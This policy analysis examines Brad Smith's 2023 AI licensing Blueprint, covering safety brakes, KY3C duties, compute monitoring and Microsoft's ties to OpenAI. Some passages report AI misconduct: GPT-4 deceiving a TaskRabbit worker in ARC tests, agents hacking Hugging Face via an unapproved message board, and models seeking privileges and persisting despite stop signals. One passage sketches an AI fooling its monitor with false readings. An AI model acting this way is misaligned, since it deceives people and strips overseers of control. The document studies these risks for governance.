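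The tests also supported less than Smith claimed. He called them rigorous and said they provided "clarity" about the models of the day, but the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which OpenAI had published two months earlier, described them as preliminary. ARC connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run code, reason step by step and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then examined whether this system, running on a cloud service with a little money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself more robust. The tasks included phishing a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server and hiding its traces.

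GPT-4 was ineffective at replicating itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. In one exercise, though, it asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out software. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment.

ARC had tested early versions of GPT-4 and could not fine-tune them. The version OpenAI released could work with longer texts and in some cases solved problems better, and both improvements are relevant to the abilities ARC was looking for. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* therefore concludes that ARC would have to test the released model, and do its own fine-tuning, before anyone could reliably judge these risks. Smith left this out, and for Claude he gave only the conclusion.

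A model that can copy itself to other computers particularly threatens the datacenter brake, because stopping the servers in one place would leave the copies running elsewhere. Cutting the connection to the grid would still protect the grid. The tests are less relevant to the application brake, which an AI system could defeat without copying itself or earning money, for example by sending false readings to the program meant to monitor it.

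GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, did no better on similar tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that it scored 0% on autonomous replication in 100 trials, though it completed some of the steps. In one task, the model had access to an account on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and had to get an open-source language model running there.

By 2026 the old results were no longer very reassuring. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the testing organization METR, described how OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face over several days while coordinating on a message board that nobody had approved.

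Other evidence from the same summer is milder. *SysAdmin* (2026) reports limited power-seeking by frontier models in tests of system administration, the work of looking after an organization's computers. Power-seeking here means trying to gain more access or control than the task requires. The AI judge used to detect it flagged all 40 runs in which the researchers explicitly told Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, to acquire privileges and persist despite signals to stop. But across all the models, 40 cases still counted as power-seeking after the researchers had calibrated the judge.

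A low rate is reassuring for most office work, but a brake is meant for rare cases, and a grid controller makes decisions all day. A regulator would want at least one brake that the AI system could not reach, such as a switch that cuts its connection to the grid and does not depend on any software the system can change. Smith's datacenter brake could have taken that form, but he asked only that it be separate from the application brake. That separation would not stop an AI system that could break into both.

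## How would the three "know your" duties have worked?

Smith proposed KY3C, the duties to know one's cloud, customer and content, because he was also worried about people who would misuse a working model. These could include a fraudster with an ordinary account or a government agency making fake videos of another country's politicians. Licenses and safety brakes, by contrast, control machines.

| Duty | Who owes it | Who relies on it | What it requires |
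|---|---|---|---|
| Know your cloud | The developer of a highly capable model | The regulator and the model's users | Run the model only in licensed datacenters |
| Know your customer | The cloud operator, the developer or the application provider, depending on the text | The regulator and law enforcement | Find out who is using the model in sensitive cases |
| Know your content | Whoever deploys the AI system | The public | Label or mark images, audio and video that AI has made or altered |

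Only the customer duty closely resembles what banks do. The cloud duty would have required a company to check its supplier, and the content duty would have required it to tell the public something about its product.

### Know your cloud

The "know your cloud" duty would have required developers to use a licensed cloud. In his September testimony, Smith said this would make it harder for bad actors to exploit weaknesses in a cloud and corrupt the models running there. An intruder might, for example, switch off the filter that blocks dangerous requests.

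The duty to "know your cloud" would have required less than its name suggests, since a developer would mostly have had to check that its cloud provider had a license. The developer could have relied on the regulator's judgment of the provider, whereas a bank has to judge its customers itself. That seems sensible, because otherwise several developers might each have had to inspect the same datacenter. Smith did not say what a developer should do if it found a weakness the regulator had missed.

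The operator would also check the developer. In the Blueprint, Smith suggested that operators who checked their customers could help regulators "get comfortable" that a developer had all its licenses. But a developer that owned its datacenter would be checking itself.

As with the datacenter license, it is unclear whether the duty covers training. The Blueprint's foreword refers to the cloud on which models are "developed and deployed", but its main text and the testimony mention only deployment. Under the narrower wording, a developer could train a model in an unlicensed datacenter and move the finished weights to a licensed one. An intruder could then have tampered with the model during training, before the licensed datacenter's protections applied.

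The duty also covers only the model. A company that builds an application on GPT-4 may keep its customers' records on other servers, and KY3C does not require it to know anything about those servers.

### Know your customer

The Record's *Tech industry leaders and White House clash over plan* reports that the US National Cybersecurity Strategy had already included customer checks by cloud companies in March 2023, two months before the Blueprint, and that executives at Amazon and other companies objected. The White House wanted to disrupt hackers who rented cloud servers to launch attacks, while Smith wanted to extend the checks to people who use powerful AI models.

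Suppose a medical clinic subscribes to a start-up's application that summarizes doctors' notes and answers questions about drugs. The application sends each request to GPT-4 through the Azure OpenAI Service, where Microsoft, the cloud operator, runs the model and returns the answer. OpenAI built the model but deals with neither the clinic nor the start-up.

Even without a new law, the start-up knows the clinic as a paying customer, and Microsoft knows the start-up the same way. Smith described the new duty differently on several occasions, and each version gives a different result.

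| Where | Who has the duty | Who would know whom in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, foreword | The company with "a direct relationship" with the customer | The start-up knows the clinic, and Microsoft knows the start-up |
| Blueprint, main text | The cloud operator, in certain cases | Microsoft knows the start-up, and perhaps the clinic |
| September testimony | The cloud operator first; developers or operators of highly sensitive applications "depending on the scenario" | The same, but OpenAI and the start-up may have to make checks too |
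| Spoken answer to Senator Marsha Blackburn | The company "offering the service" | The start-up or Microsoft, since each offers a service |
| Speech of May 25, 2023, as Insurance Journal reported it | Developers of powerful models | OpenAI keeps track of people it never deals with |

Smith wrote that the operator should know "the customers who are accessing the model", but this is hard to apply when the start-up's software sends the requests and the clinic's doctors write them. If only the start-up counts as a customer, Microsoft probably already has most of the information. If the clinic counts too, Microsoft has to get the clinic's details from the start-up.

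The foreword's version fits this example best, because each company checks the customer it deals with. Banks do something similar with correspondent accounts, which one bank holds at another. The bank that provides the account has to assess the other bank but does not normally have to identify all of that bank's customers.

The duties can still fail at the start-up. Somebody might register a fake clinic and use the application to ask for help making a dangerous pathogen. The start-up has a name and a payment card, but it may have five employees and no way of recognizing the request as dangerous. Microsoft's filters may recognize the danger, but Microsoft sees only that the request came from the start-up's account, which also sends thousands of ordinary requests.

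A bank verifies a customer's identity, judges the risk and watches the transactions itself. Here the start-up knows who the customer is and Microsoft sees the suspicious activity, so neither can do the whole job. The law could have solved this by making the start-up attach a code to each clinic's requests. When Microsoft saw something suspicious, it would send the code back, and the start-up would look up the clinic and close the account or report it. This would fail if the start-up were dishonest, but Microsoft could then investigate the start-up, which is its direct customer.

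Alternatively, Microsoft could collect every clinic's details itself. It would then have each clinic's identity and activity in one place, but the start-up would have to give its customer list to a company that also sells AI applications. Thieves could also steal the clinics' details from either company.

Smith had left open who should hold this data, and legislators would also have had to decide how long the holder must keep it. US banks must keep identifying information for five years after an account closes. At the September hearing, Smith told Senator Hawley that Microsoft lets people ask it to delete their data, and a fraudster would have reason to make such a request.

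### What counts as a sensitive use?

Smith wanted customer checks at least for "high-risk or other sensitive use cases", but he did not define those cases for KY3C. He came closest when he told Senator Ossoff that an application is high-risk if it could make a decision affecting, for example, people's privacy, civil liberties or the rights of children. The clinic's application might qualify, depending on how much its doctors rely on it.

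Customer checks would not address the most obvious danger in a clinic, though, which is that the model gives a wrong answer about a drug. Even a genuine clinic can hurt a patient this way. The fake clinic is dangerous because of the people behind it, who could ask the same question through an application for writing school essays. Smith's word "sensitive" seems to cover both dangers, but identity checks help only with the danger from fake customers.

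Since 2019, Microsoft specialists had reviewed and advised on about 600 cases of sensitive or novel AI use under the company's own rules, almost 150 of them in the 11 months before the Blueprint. A cloud operator could hardly do the same for every company that calls a model through its API, so it would need a quicker test to decide which customers to examine more closely.

### How well does the banking comparison hold up?

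Smith offered little evidence that customer checks work in banking. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he told the September hearing that they had done "a lot of good" over 30 years, though nothing was perfect. In his written statement, he called them critical to national and economic security. He gave no figures for the crime the checks had prevented or for their cost.

In 2011 the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seized or froze less than 1% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system, and probably about 0.2%. That is a poor result for the whole system of controls, which includes customer checks. But the estimate leaves out crimes that people abandoned because they could not open an account, which are hard to count.

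The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found in 2020 that more than 70% of the staff it surveyed at six federal law enforcement agencies had used banks' reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. So banks' checks may be more useful for tracing suspects than for stopping illicit money, and a similar duty for AI might mainly help the police after something had gone wrong.

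The same audit found that, among 11 banks, compliance took about 2% of operating expenses at the smallest and less than 1% at the largest, and that verifying customers' identities was among the most expensive parts. If AI followed this pattern, compliance would take a larger share of the start-up's expenses than of Microsoft's, especially under the foreword's version, which makes the start-up check every clinic.

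There are also several differences between moving money and supplying computation:

- **What monitoring reveals.** A bank can learn a lot from the amount, date and recipient of a payment. The cloud operator might notice a clinic that sends a million requests in one night, but the dangerous request could be a single short question. To find it, software would have to examine what doctors write, including their patients' symptoms.
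- **How long there is to act.** A bank can sometimes freeze an account before the money leaves. Once a model has answered a question, nobody can take the answer back.
- **Who checks the checkers.** Regulators already examine banks. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025) describes cloud computing as a $600 billion market that is dominated by Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet and is "unregulated". Smith's datacenter license would have given customer checks a regulator, so KY3C could not have worked well without the rest of his plan.
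- **Where rejected customers go.** Somebody whom a cloud operator turns away can switch to an open model, and in that case no company has a customer to know.

Unlike a bank clerk looking at a passport, the operator can also see how a customer behaves. In the testimony, Smith said the main cloud companies already look for attackers using technical clues and machine learning, disable accounts, and assess new ones for fraud. This monitoring may catch a criminal who passes the document check with a stolen identity. It is probably the more useful part of the comparison with banks, although companies were doing much of it without a new law.

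### The privacy objection

Closer monitoring of customers would also tell an operator more about people who have done nothing wrong. At the hearing, Ossoff asked how anyone could control a dangerous, easily portable model without an inconceivable level of surveillance. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, answered that he worried about governments deploying unprecedented surveillance to capture "the entire chain of AI", which he thought was impossible anyway. Neither man was speaking specifically about KY3C, but customer checks would be part of such a chain.

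Others made the objection directly when the US government proposed identity checks on foreign cloud customers in 2024. The Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) argued that the checks endangered consumers and free speech online. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business group, called customer checks for cloud companies "costly, burdensome". That proposal was narrower than Smith's in one respect. ITPro's *US proposes new 'know-your-customer' restrictions on cloud providers* describes a duty to find out whether foreigners were using American datacenters to train AI models, whereas Smith's duty would also apply to an American clinic using a finished model.

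Smith had expected the objection. He wrote in the testimony that lawmakers would have to balance security and crime prevention against privacy and freedom of expression. He thought they could if they regulated only the riskiest uses and added adequate safeguards.

Checking only customers with high-risk uses would flag far fewer innocent customers but could miss more malicious ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an operator has a million customers, of whom 100 are malicious, and its checks flag 90% of the malicious customers and 1% of the others. If it checks everyone, it flags 90 malicious customers and 9,999 innocent ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 of the customers it flags are malicious. If it checks only 10,000 customers with high-risk uses, and half of the malicious customers are among them, it flags 45 malicious customers and about 100 innocent ones.

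Smith's approach is much better for privacy in this example, because the operator investigates about 9,900 fewer innocent people. But it misses the 50 malicious customers outside the high-risk group, perhaps including the one who asked about the pathogen through the essay application. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much harm those 50 could do and how well the operator can choose the group.

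It would be hard for operators to choose which customers to check. They have to know something about every customer before they can tell which uses are sensitive, and a malicious customer will describe the use as harmless. The law could let operators start from information they already have, such as the type of model, the volume of requests and warnings from filters, and ask for identity documents only when that information gave them a reason to. This would be less intrusive than checking everyone's documents, but operators would still have to monitor everyone's requests automatically.

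Microsoft took a similar position when it faced an actual proposal. Friedman (2024), in *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*, reports that the company asked the Commerce Department to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" from the 2024 rule. This is consistent with Smith's wish to concentrate on the riskiest cases, and shows that Microsoft did not think copying the banks' paperwork would be enough to make the idea work.

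### Know your content

The third duty was for the public. In his speech on May 25, Smith said his biggest concern about AI was deepfakes, which are realistic but false images, video or audio. He therefore wanted labels on content that AI had made and on originals that people had altered with AI.

The Blueprint did not clearly say who should attach the label. In his testimony, Smith gave the duty to "deployers of AI systems", at least where there was a significant risk of harm. If the clinic's application also made short videos explaining knee operations, the start-up and the clinic might each count as the deployer. Under this wording, a harmless video might not need a label, but a fake video of the clinic's best-known surgeon recommending a drug probably would.

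Smith proposed two technologies for the labels. Provenance data is a record of where a file came from. Microsoft had helped to found the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), along with Adobe, the BBC, Intel, Sony and Truepic, to write a common standard for such records. In simplified form, the standard works like this:

1. When a camera or an AI tool creates a file, its software writes a record of the file's origin.
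2. The software also calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
3. It signs the record and the hash with a secret digital key.
4. A viewer's software checks the signature and calculates the hash again. If the codes match, nobody has altered the file since the signing.

In the week of the Blueprint, Microsoft announced that it would use the standard to mark images and videos from its Designer and Bing Image Creator products. A signed record can hold a lot of detail and is hard to forge, but it is easily lost, since a screenshot of the picture doesn't keep it. A missing record doesn't show whether a picture is genuine, because most genuine photographs don't have one.

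A watermark is a pattern in the image or sound itself that software can detect even if people do not notice it. Unlike a separate record, it can survive a screenshot, but heavy editing may destroy it. It also depends on the maker's cooperation, because a person with an open model can leave it out.

William Dally of Nvidia told the senators that these technologies complement each other because cameras and audio recorders can sign genuine recordings, while watermarks identify synthetic ones. Smith spoke less precisely of "a provenance system, watermarking for legitimate content", which conflates the two. The difference matters because people who make deepfakes will not label them voluntarily. Signing genuine recordings requires cooperation only from honest people, but viewers then have to become suspicious of anything unsigned.

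Smith gave the senators a hard case in which someone uses AI to change what a presidential candidate says in a real video of a speech. If the original carries a C2PA record, a viewer can confirm that it is genuine, but the altered copy may have no record or watermark. Smith said a company that detects the fake could either take it down or relabel it. He said taking it down would make Microsoft a censor, and he leaned toward relabeling.

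Blumenthal pointed out that a campaign can change within minutes or hours, so a correct label could arrive too late. Hartzog worried that disclosure alone might help a little but would not change the advertising business that spreads the lie. Relabeling also requires the company to detect the fake first, which the labels were supposed to make easier.

### Written text

When Senator Kennedy asked whether people should have a right to know that AI had produced something, Smith said yes for audio, video and images but made an exception for some writing. He said that senators do not announce which paragraph of a speech their staff wrote, and that somebody who uses AI for a first draft can likewise make the text their own.

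This is reasonable for a doctor who edits an AI draft of a letter and signs it. It is less reasonable for an application that sends thousands of letters that nobody has read. Text alone can also do the kind of harm that worried Smith about video. For example, it can spread propaganda like the foreign campaign about the Maui fires that he and Senator Hirono had discussed earlier in the hearing, which included claims that survivors should not trust the government's disaster agency.

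Kennedy also wanted people to know who owned the "robot". Smith generally agreed, but he mentioned the *Federalist Papers*, the essays supporting the US Constitution that first appeared under a pseudonym. Disclosing who owns the AI would reveal more about a political writer than disclosing only that AI was used.

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark what the systems produce, including text, so that software can detect it as artificial. The Act set a starting date of August 2, 2026 for this requirement and exempts tools that only assist with standard editing. Publishers must also disclose that AI wrote a text on a matter of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. That exception resembles Smith's point about speechwriters, but it requires human review.

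By then companies had made more progress on attaching labels than on showing them to people. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* made a fake video with OpenAI's video generator Sora, which attaches C2PA records, and uploaded it to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told users the video was not real. Smith's content duty might not have changed this, because it fell on companies that deploy AI systems, and a social platform can show millions of people a fake video without deploying any AI to make it.

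## Could a datacenter operator see enough to enforce the rules?

Smith's plan needed someone to notice when a developer trained a powerful model without telling the regulator, and the datacenter operator was the obvious candidate. In the Blueprint, Smith suggested that operators report heavy computing use that looked like a large training run, so that a regulator could investigate. He called this "one possible approach" and did not explain how an operator would recognize such a run.

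The biggest runs would be hard to miss. Suppose the law requires a report at 10^26 operations, and a developer rents 10,000 chips, about as many GPUs as OpenAI had in Iowa. If each chip sustains 10^15 operations a second, the whole cluster performs 10^19 a second, and the run takes

10^26 / 10^19 = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days.

By then the developer has used almost 28 million chip-hours. At a hypothetical price of $2 per chip-hour, it owes the operator about $56 million. The operator would learn all this from billing alone.

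A month after the September hearing, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) developed the idea into a detailed proposal for a law, modeled partly on banking. Egan and Heim did not test the proposal. Cloud companies charge by the chip-hour, so they can calculate a customer's total number of operations from the bill without looking at the customer's data. Egan and Heim suggested starting with a threshold near the computation used for GPT-4, whose training cost an estimated $50 million, so that the rules would affect only a handful of customers.

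For customers above the threshold, the operator would identify each company, its directors and the people who ultimately own it, check them against government lists, and report high-risk customers. The government could order the operator to cut a customer off. Egan and Heim also wanted the checks to confirm that the customer was a real legal entity, in case an AI system tried to rent chips for itself.

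Egan and Heim proposed warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. In the example above, the first warning would come on day 58 and the second on day 93, which is late if the regulator wants a say in whether the run goes ahead. But they expected operators to know much sooner, because chips were scarce and anyone who wanted thousands of them had to ask in advance, usually by negotiating with a sales team. They also expected most customers to be far below or far above the threshold.

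The total on the bill is only a rough guide to the size of one model, though. Developers run many experiments before the final training run, and Egan and Heim noted that the whole project can take two to four times as much computation as that run. A customer whose total reaches 10^26 operations may therefore have trained a model with only 2.5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25. Chips also rarely work at full speed, so multiplying chip-hours by the maximum speed gives the most computation the customer could have done. If that figure is below the threshold, the operator can rule out a reportable run. If it is above, the operator has to find out more.

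### What an operator can see without reading customer data

For *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues interviewed six commercial computing providers, read companies' privacy policies and reviewed published research on datacenter workloads. They concluded that operators already had most of the information they would need to identify a large training run and estimate its size.

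| Information | Do operators already collect it? | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's name, payment details and internet address | Yes | Who is probably renting the chips |
| Number and type of chips, and hours of use | Yes | The most computation the customer can have done |
| Power use and traffic between servers | Yes | Whether the chips are working together on one job |
| How busy the chips and their memory are | Some operators do | Whether the job looks like training or something else |
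| The customer's code, data and model settings | Normally not, by design | What kind of model it is and what it learned from |

Large training runs look distinctive. Heim and colleagues expected a large run in 2024 to keep tens of thousands of chips fairly constantly busy, with regular patterns of communication between them and little internet traffic. A model serving the public constantly exchanges messages with its users, and its chips would probably be busier at some hours than at others. Other work, such as graphics and scientific simulation, also uses these chips, but Heim and colleagues thought operators could usually tell it apart from AI.

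None of this shows what the model is for. Egan and Heim suggested asking customers to describe their purpose in general terms, but conceded that operators would struggle to verify the descriptions. Some cloud companies sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for the operator to look at the customer's data.

Operators also cannot check what type of data a customer is training on without direct access to it, as Heim and colleagues pointed out. This matters for the most dangerous models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set special reporting requirements for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. Smith's hypothetical academic, whose small model could help somebody create a virus, might therefore rent a modest number of chips and look like any other customer. Egan and Heim accepted this limit, writing that some less advanced models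 already raised concerns about biochemical weapons, but that a threshold low enough to catch them would bring in too much information to be useful.

Even with complete access to the code and data, the operator would not know what the finished model could do. Somebody would have to test it, so operators could at most tell the regulator which models to ask about.

Heim and colleagues hoped that confidential computing might eventually help. A secure part of the chip could certify a particular fact, for example that a customer had trained on permitted data, while keeping everything else secret. They said this needed more research.

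### How often would the operator be wrong?

An operator could write simple rules for recognizing training runs, or train a program to classify workloads. In the best-known result that Heim and colleagues cite, from 2022, programs of this kind were 95% accurate at telling apart AI jobs that used ten different model designs. The researchers had recorded more than 3,000 jobs on a computing cluster at MIT, including measurements of how hard the chips were working. Other researchers reached similar accuracy on other kinds of heavy computing, some using only the amount of electricity each job drew.

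The 95% figure measures how well the programs identified a model's design, but a regulator would want to know whether a job was a very large training run. Heim and colleagues also cautioned that the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, which probably made them more uniform than real customers' jobs in a commercial datacenter, and had used only a few types and sizes of equipment.

Heim and colleagues also thought that a 5% error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to the government. Suppose an operator handles 2,000 AI jobs in a year, and four of them are training runs above the threshold. A classifier that is wrong 5% of the time would flag about 100 innocent jobs along with the four. If the operator first uses billing records to exclude every job too small to reach the threshold, and 20 remain, the classifier would wrongly flag about one.

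Heim and colleagues suggested a procedure along these lines:

1. The operator lists the equipment it offers that could train a frontier model at a reasonable speed and cost.
2. It runs or simulates different jobs on that equipment and records how they look.
3. It uses the records to write rules, or to train a classifier, and tests the results.
4. It verifies the identity of every customer who wants the listed equipment, asks what the customer plans to do, and compares the answer with what the equipment is actually doing.

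If the customer's answer conflicts with the measurements, or the classifier's result is inconclusive, the operator asks more questions before it involves the regulator, much as a bank does with an unusual payment. The customer may have a good explanation, such as training several smaller models one after another.

The procedure works best with customers who are not trying to hide anything, because a determined customer can disguise a workload, though this usually slows it down. Heim and colleagues expected the temptation to grow as models became more valuable.

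Later proposals have asked operators to do more. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have them log all access and usage under each user's identity, report suspicious activity, and refuse to supply computing above a set level to anyone they had not verified. It also suggests that chips report heavy use to the authorities, so the regulator would not have to depend on the operator. It calls the scheme a natural extension of the success of customer checks in finance, but that overstates how well those checks have worked.

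Governments still lagged behind these proposals in 2026, when the regulators that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* examined relied on developers' own figures. The technique Smith needed was probably good enough for the largest runs in 2023, but a regulator would want to know how accurate a classifier is in working commercial datacenters before punishing anybody based on its results.

### Is there a chokepoint?

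An operator can report only on its own customers. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Blumenthal compared AI to nuclear technology at the September hearing, noting that governments restrict the sale of a few items essential for enriching uranium. Dally repeated that AI has no chokepoint and warned that the United States would lose its lead in the technology if programmers switched to rival chips.

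Smith answered that he did not want to look back after retiring and find that Microsoft had done something bad because somebody else would have done it otherwise. He called principles "the best reason in the world to lose some business". This is a good reason for Microsoft to turn a customer away, but Smith did not address Dally's point that the customer would get the computing anyway.

Smith's plan does not need the chokepoint that Dally said did not exist, a place everybody has to pass through. Smith had called datacenters a control point, which can be useful even if some people go around it, as long as doing so is harder. Dally told the senators that American systems might be the most efficient and the easiest to use. If a rival's chips sustained half as many operations a second, the developer in the example would need either twice as many chips, 20,000, or 231 days instead of 116. A start-up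 might decide to stay and get a license, while a government with a military reason for building the model would probably accept the extra chips or time.

American technology companies also owned most of the world's large datacenters, according to Egan and Heim, who cited an estimate of 335 to 1,325 sites with a capacity above 10 megawatts, enough for a large training run. Only a minority of these sites held AI chips, and nobody knew exactly how many. Egan and Heim thought that even a purely American scheme would matter around the world, but that if the United States acted alone for long, it could drive customers to countries with looser rules, so they wanted to bring in Europe and Japan. Smith also told the hearing that coordination was more likely to start among like-minded governments than through a global body.

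They also argued for controlling the cloud on the grounds that an operator can stop renting out computing at any time, while a company cannot take back a chip it has exported or control what the buyer does with it. So even if Dally was right about chips, cloud operators would have more power over foreign customers than Nvidia does, for as long as those customers keep renting.

### What happens when the model leaves?

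The operator loses that power once the customer takes the finished model away. Dally made this point with his USB drive, and Smith conceded in the Blueprint that a model's weights, which he called the "crown jewels", were easy to move between countries.

The arithmetic supports them both. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Copying it over an ordinary fast connection of one gigabit a second would take about four and a half hours. After using 10,000 chips for 116 days, the developer in the example could therefore move the trained model to another country in an afternoon.

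An operator might notice a transfer of that size, but datacenters routinely send out enormous amounts of data, and developers have ordinary reasons to copy their own models. Smith wanted operators to protect models from thieves, but that protection would not stop a developer from moving its own weights elsewhere.

At the hearing, Ossoff asked how anyone could know what people were loading onto a device that might not be connected to the internet. Hartzog agreed that there were limits to what anyone would know. Serving a powerful model to millions of people still takes many chips, so an operator could notice a large unlicensed service. A small group who wanted the model only for themselves would need far fewer chips and might never rent from a licensed operator. This is a problem for Smith's proposal, because he was at least as worried about a few people making a weapon as about a popular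 chatbot without a license.

Better training methods also reduce what an operator can see. If the computation needed for a given level of capability falls threefold a year, a developer could match the 116-day model on the same 10,000 chips in about 39 days a year later, and in about 13 days a year after that. At the sixfold rate that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates, the run two years later would take a little over three days. The largest runs would still stand out, since leading developers keep using more computation. But the operator would gradually lose the ability to spot training runs for models as capable as those at the frontier only a year or two earlier.

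Developers who own their chips pose a different problem because no outside company bills them for computing. Heim and colleagues wanted the rules to cover companies such as Meta, which provide computing mostly for their own use, so that a company could not avoid the rules by calling its training internal. Smith's license would also have covered these companies, but they would have been reporting on themselves. A regulator could at least find out from the local electricity supplier that a site existed. If each chip and its share of the cooling used about one kilowatt, 10,000 chips would need 10 megawatts, and the supplier would know about that demand.

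When a developer rents from several companies, each one also sees less. An operator that supplies a third of a developer's computing may have no reason to report anything. Operators could share information, but Egan and Heim warned that American competition law might restrict this and asked the government for guidance. They mentioned a cryptographic method, private set intersection, that lets two companies identify their shared customers without revealing the rest of their lists.

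### Detecting training runs and policing use

Operators are in a good position to detect large training runs on rented chips because they know who is paying and how much computing the customer has used. They can also switch the chips off. Heim and colleagues suggested making the operator ask for proof that the developer had notified the government before it supplied the computing for a run above the threshold. This would enforce Smith's first licensing requirement, advance notice, much better than a report that arrived when the run was nearly over. An operator could also limit a suspicious customer's computing during an investigation, which is less drastic than closing the account.

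The law would also have to give operators a reason to report. Egan and Heim noted that American regulators did not enforce the reporting rules in the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering, between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, banks' reports increased sharply. Cloud companies would also have a reason to keep quiet, since they would be reporting some of their biggest customers. The threat of losing a datacenter license might be enough to make them report, if the regulator were willing to revoke one.

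Enforcing rules on how people use a model is much harder, and depends on what the operator sells. If a customer rents chips and loads its own model onto them, the operator normally doesn't see the questions or the answers. Heim and colleagues judged that operators could easily block an account, but could not yet block a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. If the operator sells access to a model that it runs itself, as Microsoft does with GPT-4, its filters can examine each request. The safety measures that Microsoft was building for open-source models would have to read a dangerous request, or run inside the customer's own software, to block it. Customers buy confidential computing to prevent that kind of access.

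An operator would also have trouble enforcing deployment licenses. It could probably tell that a customer was running a large AI service and ask to see its license, but it would have to take the customer's word that the licensed model was the one running. An operator could therefore catch an unreported training run more easily than an unlicensed model in use, although Smith wanted the model license to be mostly a license to deploy.

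## How did the plan fit Microsoft's role as OpenAI's computing supplier?

In 2023 Microsoft was the cloud operator best placed to notice a large OpenAI training run, and it also stood to make a lot of money from one. Smith was asking governments to license a kind of datacenter that his company already owned, for models it already sold. This is a reason to work out who would have paid for each part of the plan and who would have gained, though it does not make the plan a bad one.

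### Microsoft and OpenAI in 2023

OpenAI started as a small nonprofit laboratory. The Argentine newspaper Ámbito reports in *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre* that Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI's for-profit arm in 2019. OpenAI could then run its work only on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and no other cloud company could sell its technology to businesses. Microsoft's investment eventually passed $13 billion. OpenAI's investors could share its profits up to a cap, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

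Smith explained in the Blueprint that Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 because OpenAI needed computing and had trouble paying for it, partly as a result of being a nonprofit. Microsoft then built the Iowa supercomputer for OpenAI's exclusive use. Each of its GPU servers could exchange 400 gigabits a second with the rest of the machine, so that thousands of chips could work on one model.

By 2023 Microsoft was earning money from GPT-4 by supplying the computing and by putting OpenAI's models into its own products, such as Bing Chat and GitHub Copilot. It also sold other companies access to GPT-4 through the Azure OpenAI Service.

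Smith described most of this openly. In the Blueprint, he gave Microsoft's facilities in Iowa as his example of the kind of datacenter that should need a license. He did not estimate what licensing would cost Microsoft or how much business it might bring.

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft undercut Smith's argument that licensing would leave developers with several cloud vendors to choose from. OpenAI developed GPT-4, his main example, but the contract allowed it to use only Microsoft's cloud. The "know your cloud" rule would have required OpenAI to confirm that Microsoft, its investor, had a license.

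Microsoft's check on OpenAI was more of a problem. If OpenAI had begun a reportable training run without telling the regulator, Microsoft would have had to report a company whose profits it hoped to share, over a model it planned to sell. The threat of losing its datacenter license would have given Microsoft a reason to report anyway. A regulator could have sent its own inspectors to examine the billing records, as bank supervisors do with loans to a bank's own shareholders, but the Blueprint has no special rule for an operator that has invested in a developer.

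### Who would have paid, and who would have gained?

The effect of a license depends a lot on what a company already has. This is roughly how Smith's requirements would have fallen on different organizations:

| Organization | Main costs | Main benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Security standards, customer checks and safety brakes at its own sites; possible delays to OpenAI's models | More business from developers who need a licensed datacenter |
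| Amazon's and Google's clouds | The same duties | The same business, except from OpenAI |
| Small companies that rent out GPUs | The same duties, with fewer customers to pay for them | A license might reassure customers who would otherwise prefer a famous name |
| Developers with their own datacenters | A license for the model and another for the site | They would not have to rent from a competitor |
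| Developers of powerful open models | Possibly no legal way to release the weights | Few |
| Universities | Little for small models, a great deal for frontier ones | Subsidized computing and access to companies' models |

How heavily a license would burden small operators depends on how much of its cost is fixed. To use invented figures, if security staff, audits and customer checks cost every operator $20 million a year, an operator with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.2% of it on the license, and one with $200 million would spend 10%. Real costs would rise somewhat with size, so the gap would probably be narrower, as it is between small and large banks.

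A small operator could also avoid needing a license by hosting only ordinary models. It would have lost little business by doing so in 2023, when few models like GPT-4 existed, but the business open to unlicensed operators would have shrunk as more training runs passed a fixed compute threshold.

The plan could also have helped companies that already had a model on the market. Smith did not say whether GPT-4 would need a license or only its successors would. If the law applied only to new releases, OpenAI and Microsoft could have kept selling GPT-4 while a competitor with an equally capable model waited for a license. Legislators could have avoided this by giving existing models a deadline to get licensed.

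The plan would also have given Microsoft more information about OpenAI's competitors. If one of them rents chips from Microsoft, Microsoft can already tell from the bill when a large training run has begun. The new duties would have required it to ask customers more questions in sensitive cases, and the Blueprint has no rule against using the answers to help Microsoft's own AI business. Contracts may already forbid this, but a law would be safer.

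### Open models and universities

Open models would have had the most trouble meeting the requirements. In Smith's chart, a license covers deploying a highly capable model in a licensed datacenter and monitoring it afterwards. A developer who publishes the weights cannot promise either. Taken literally, the chart would have banned publishing the weights of any model above the threshold, however well the developer had tested it.

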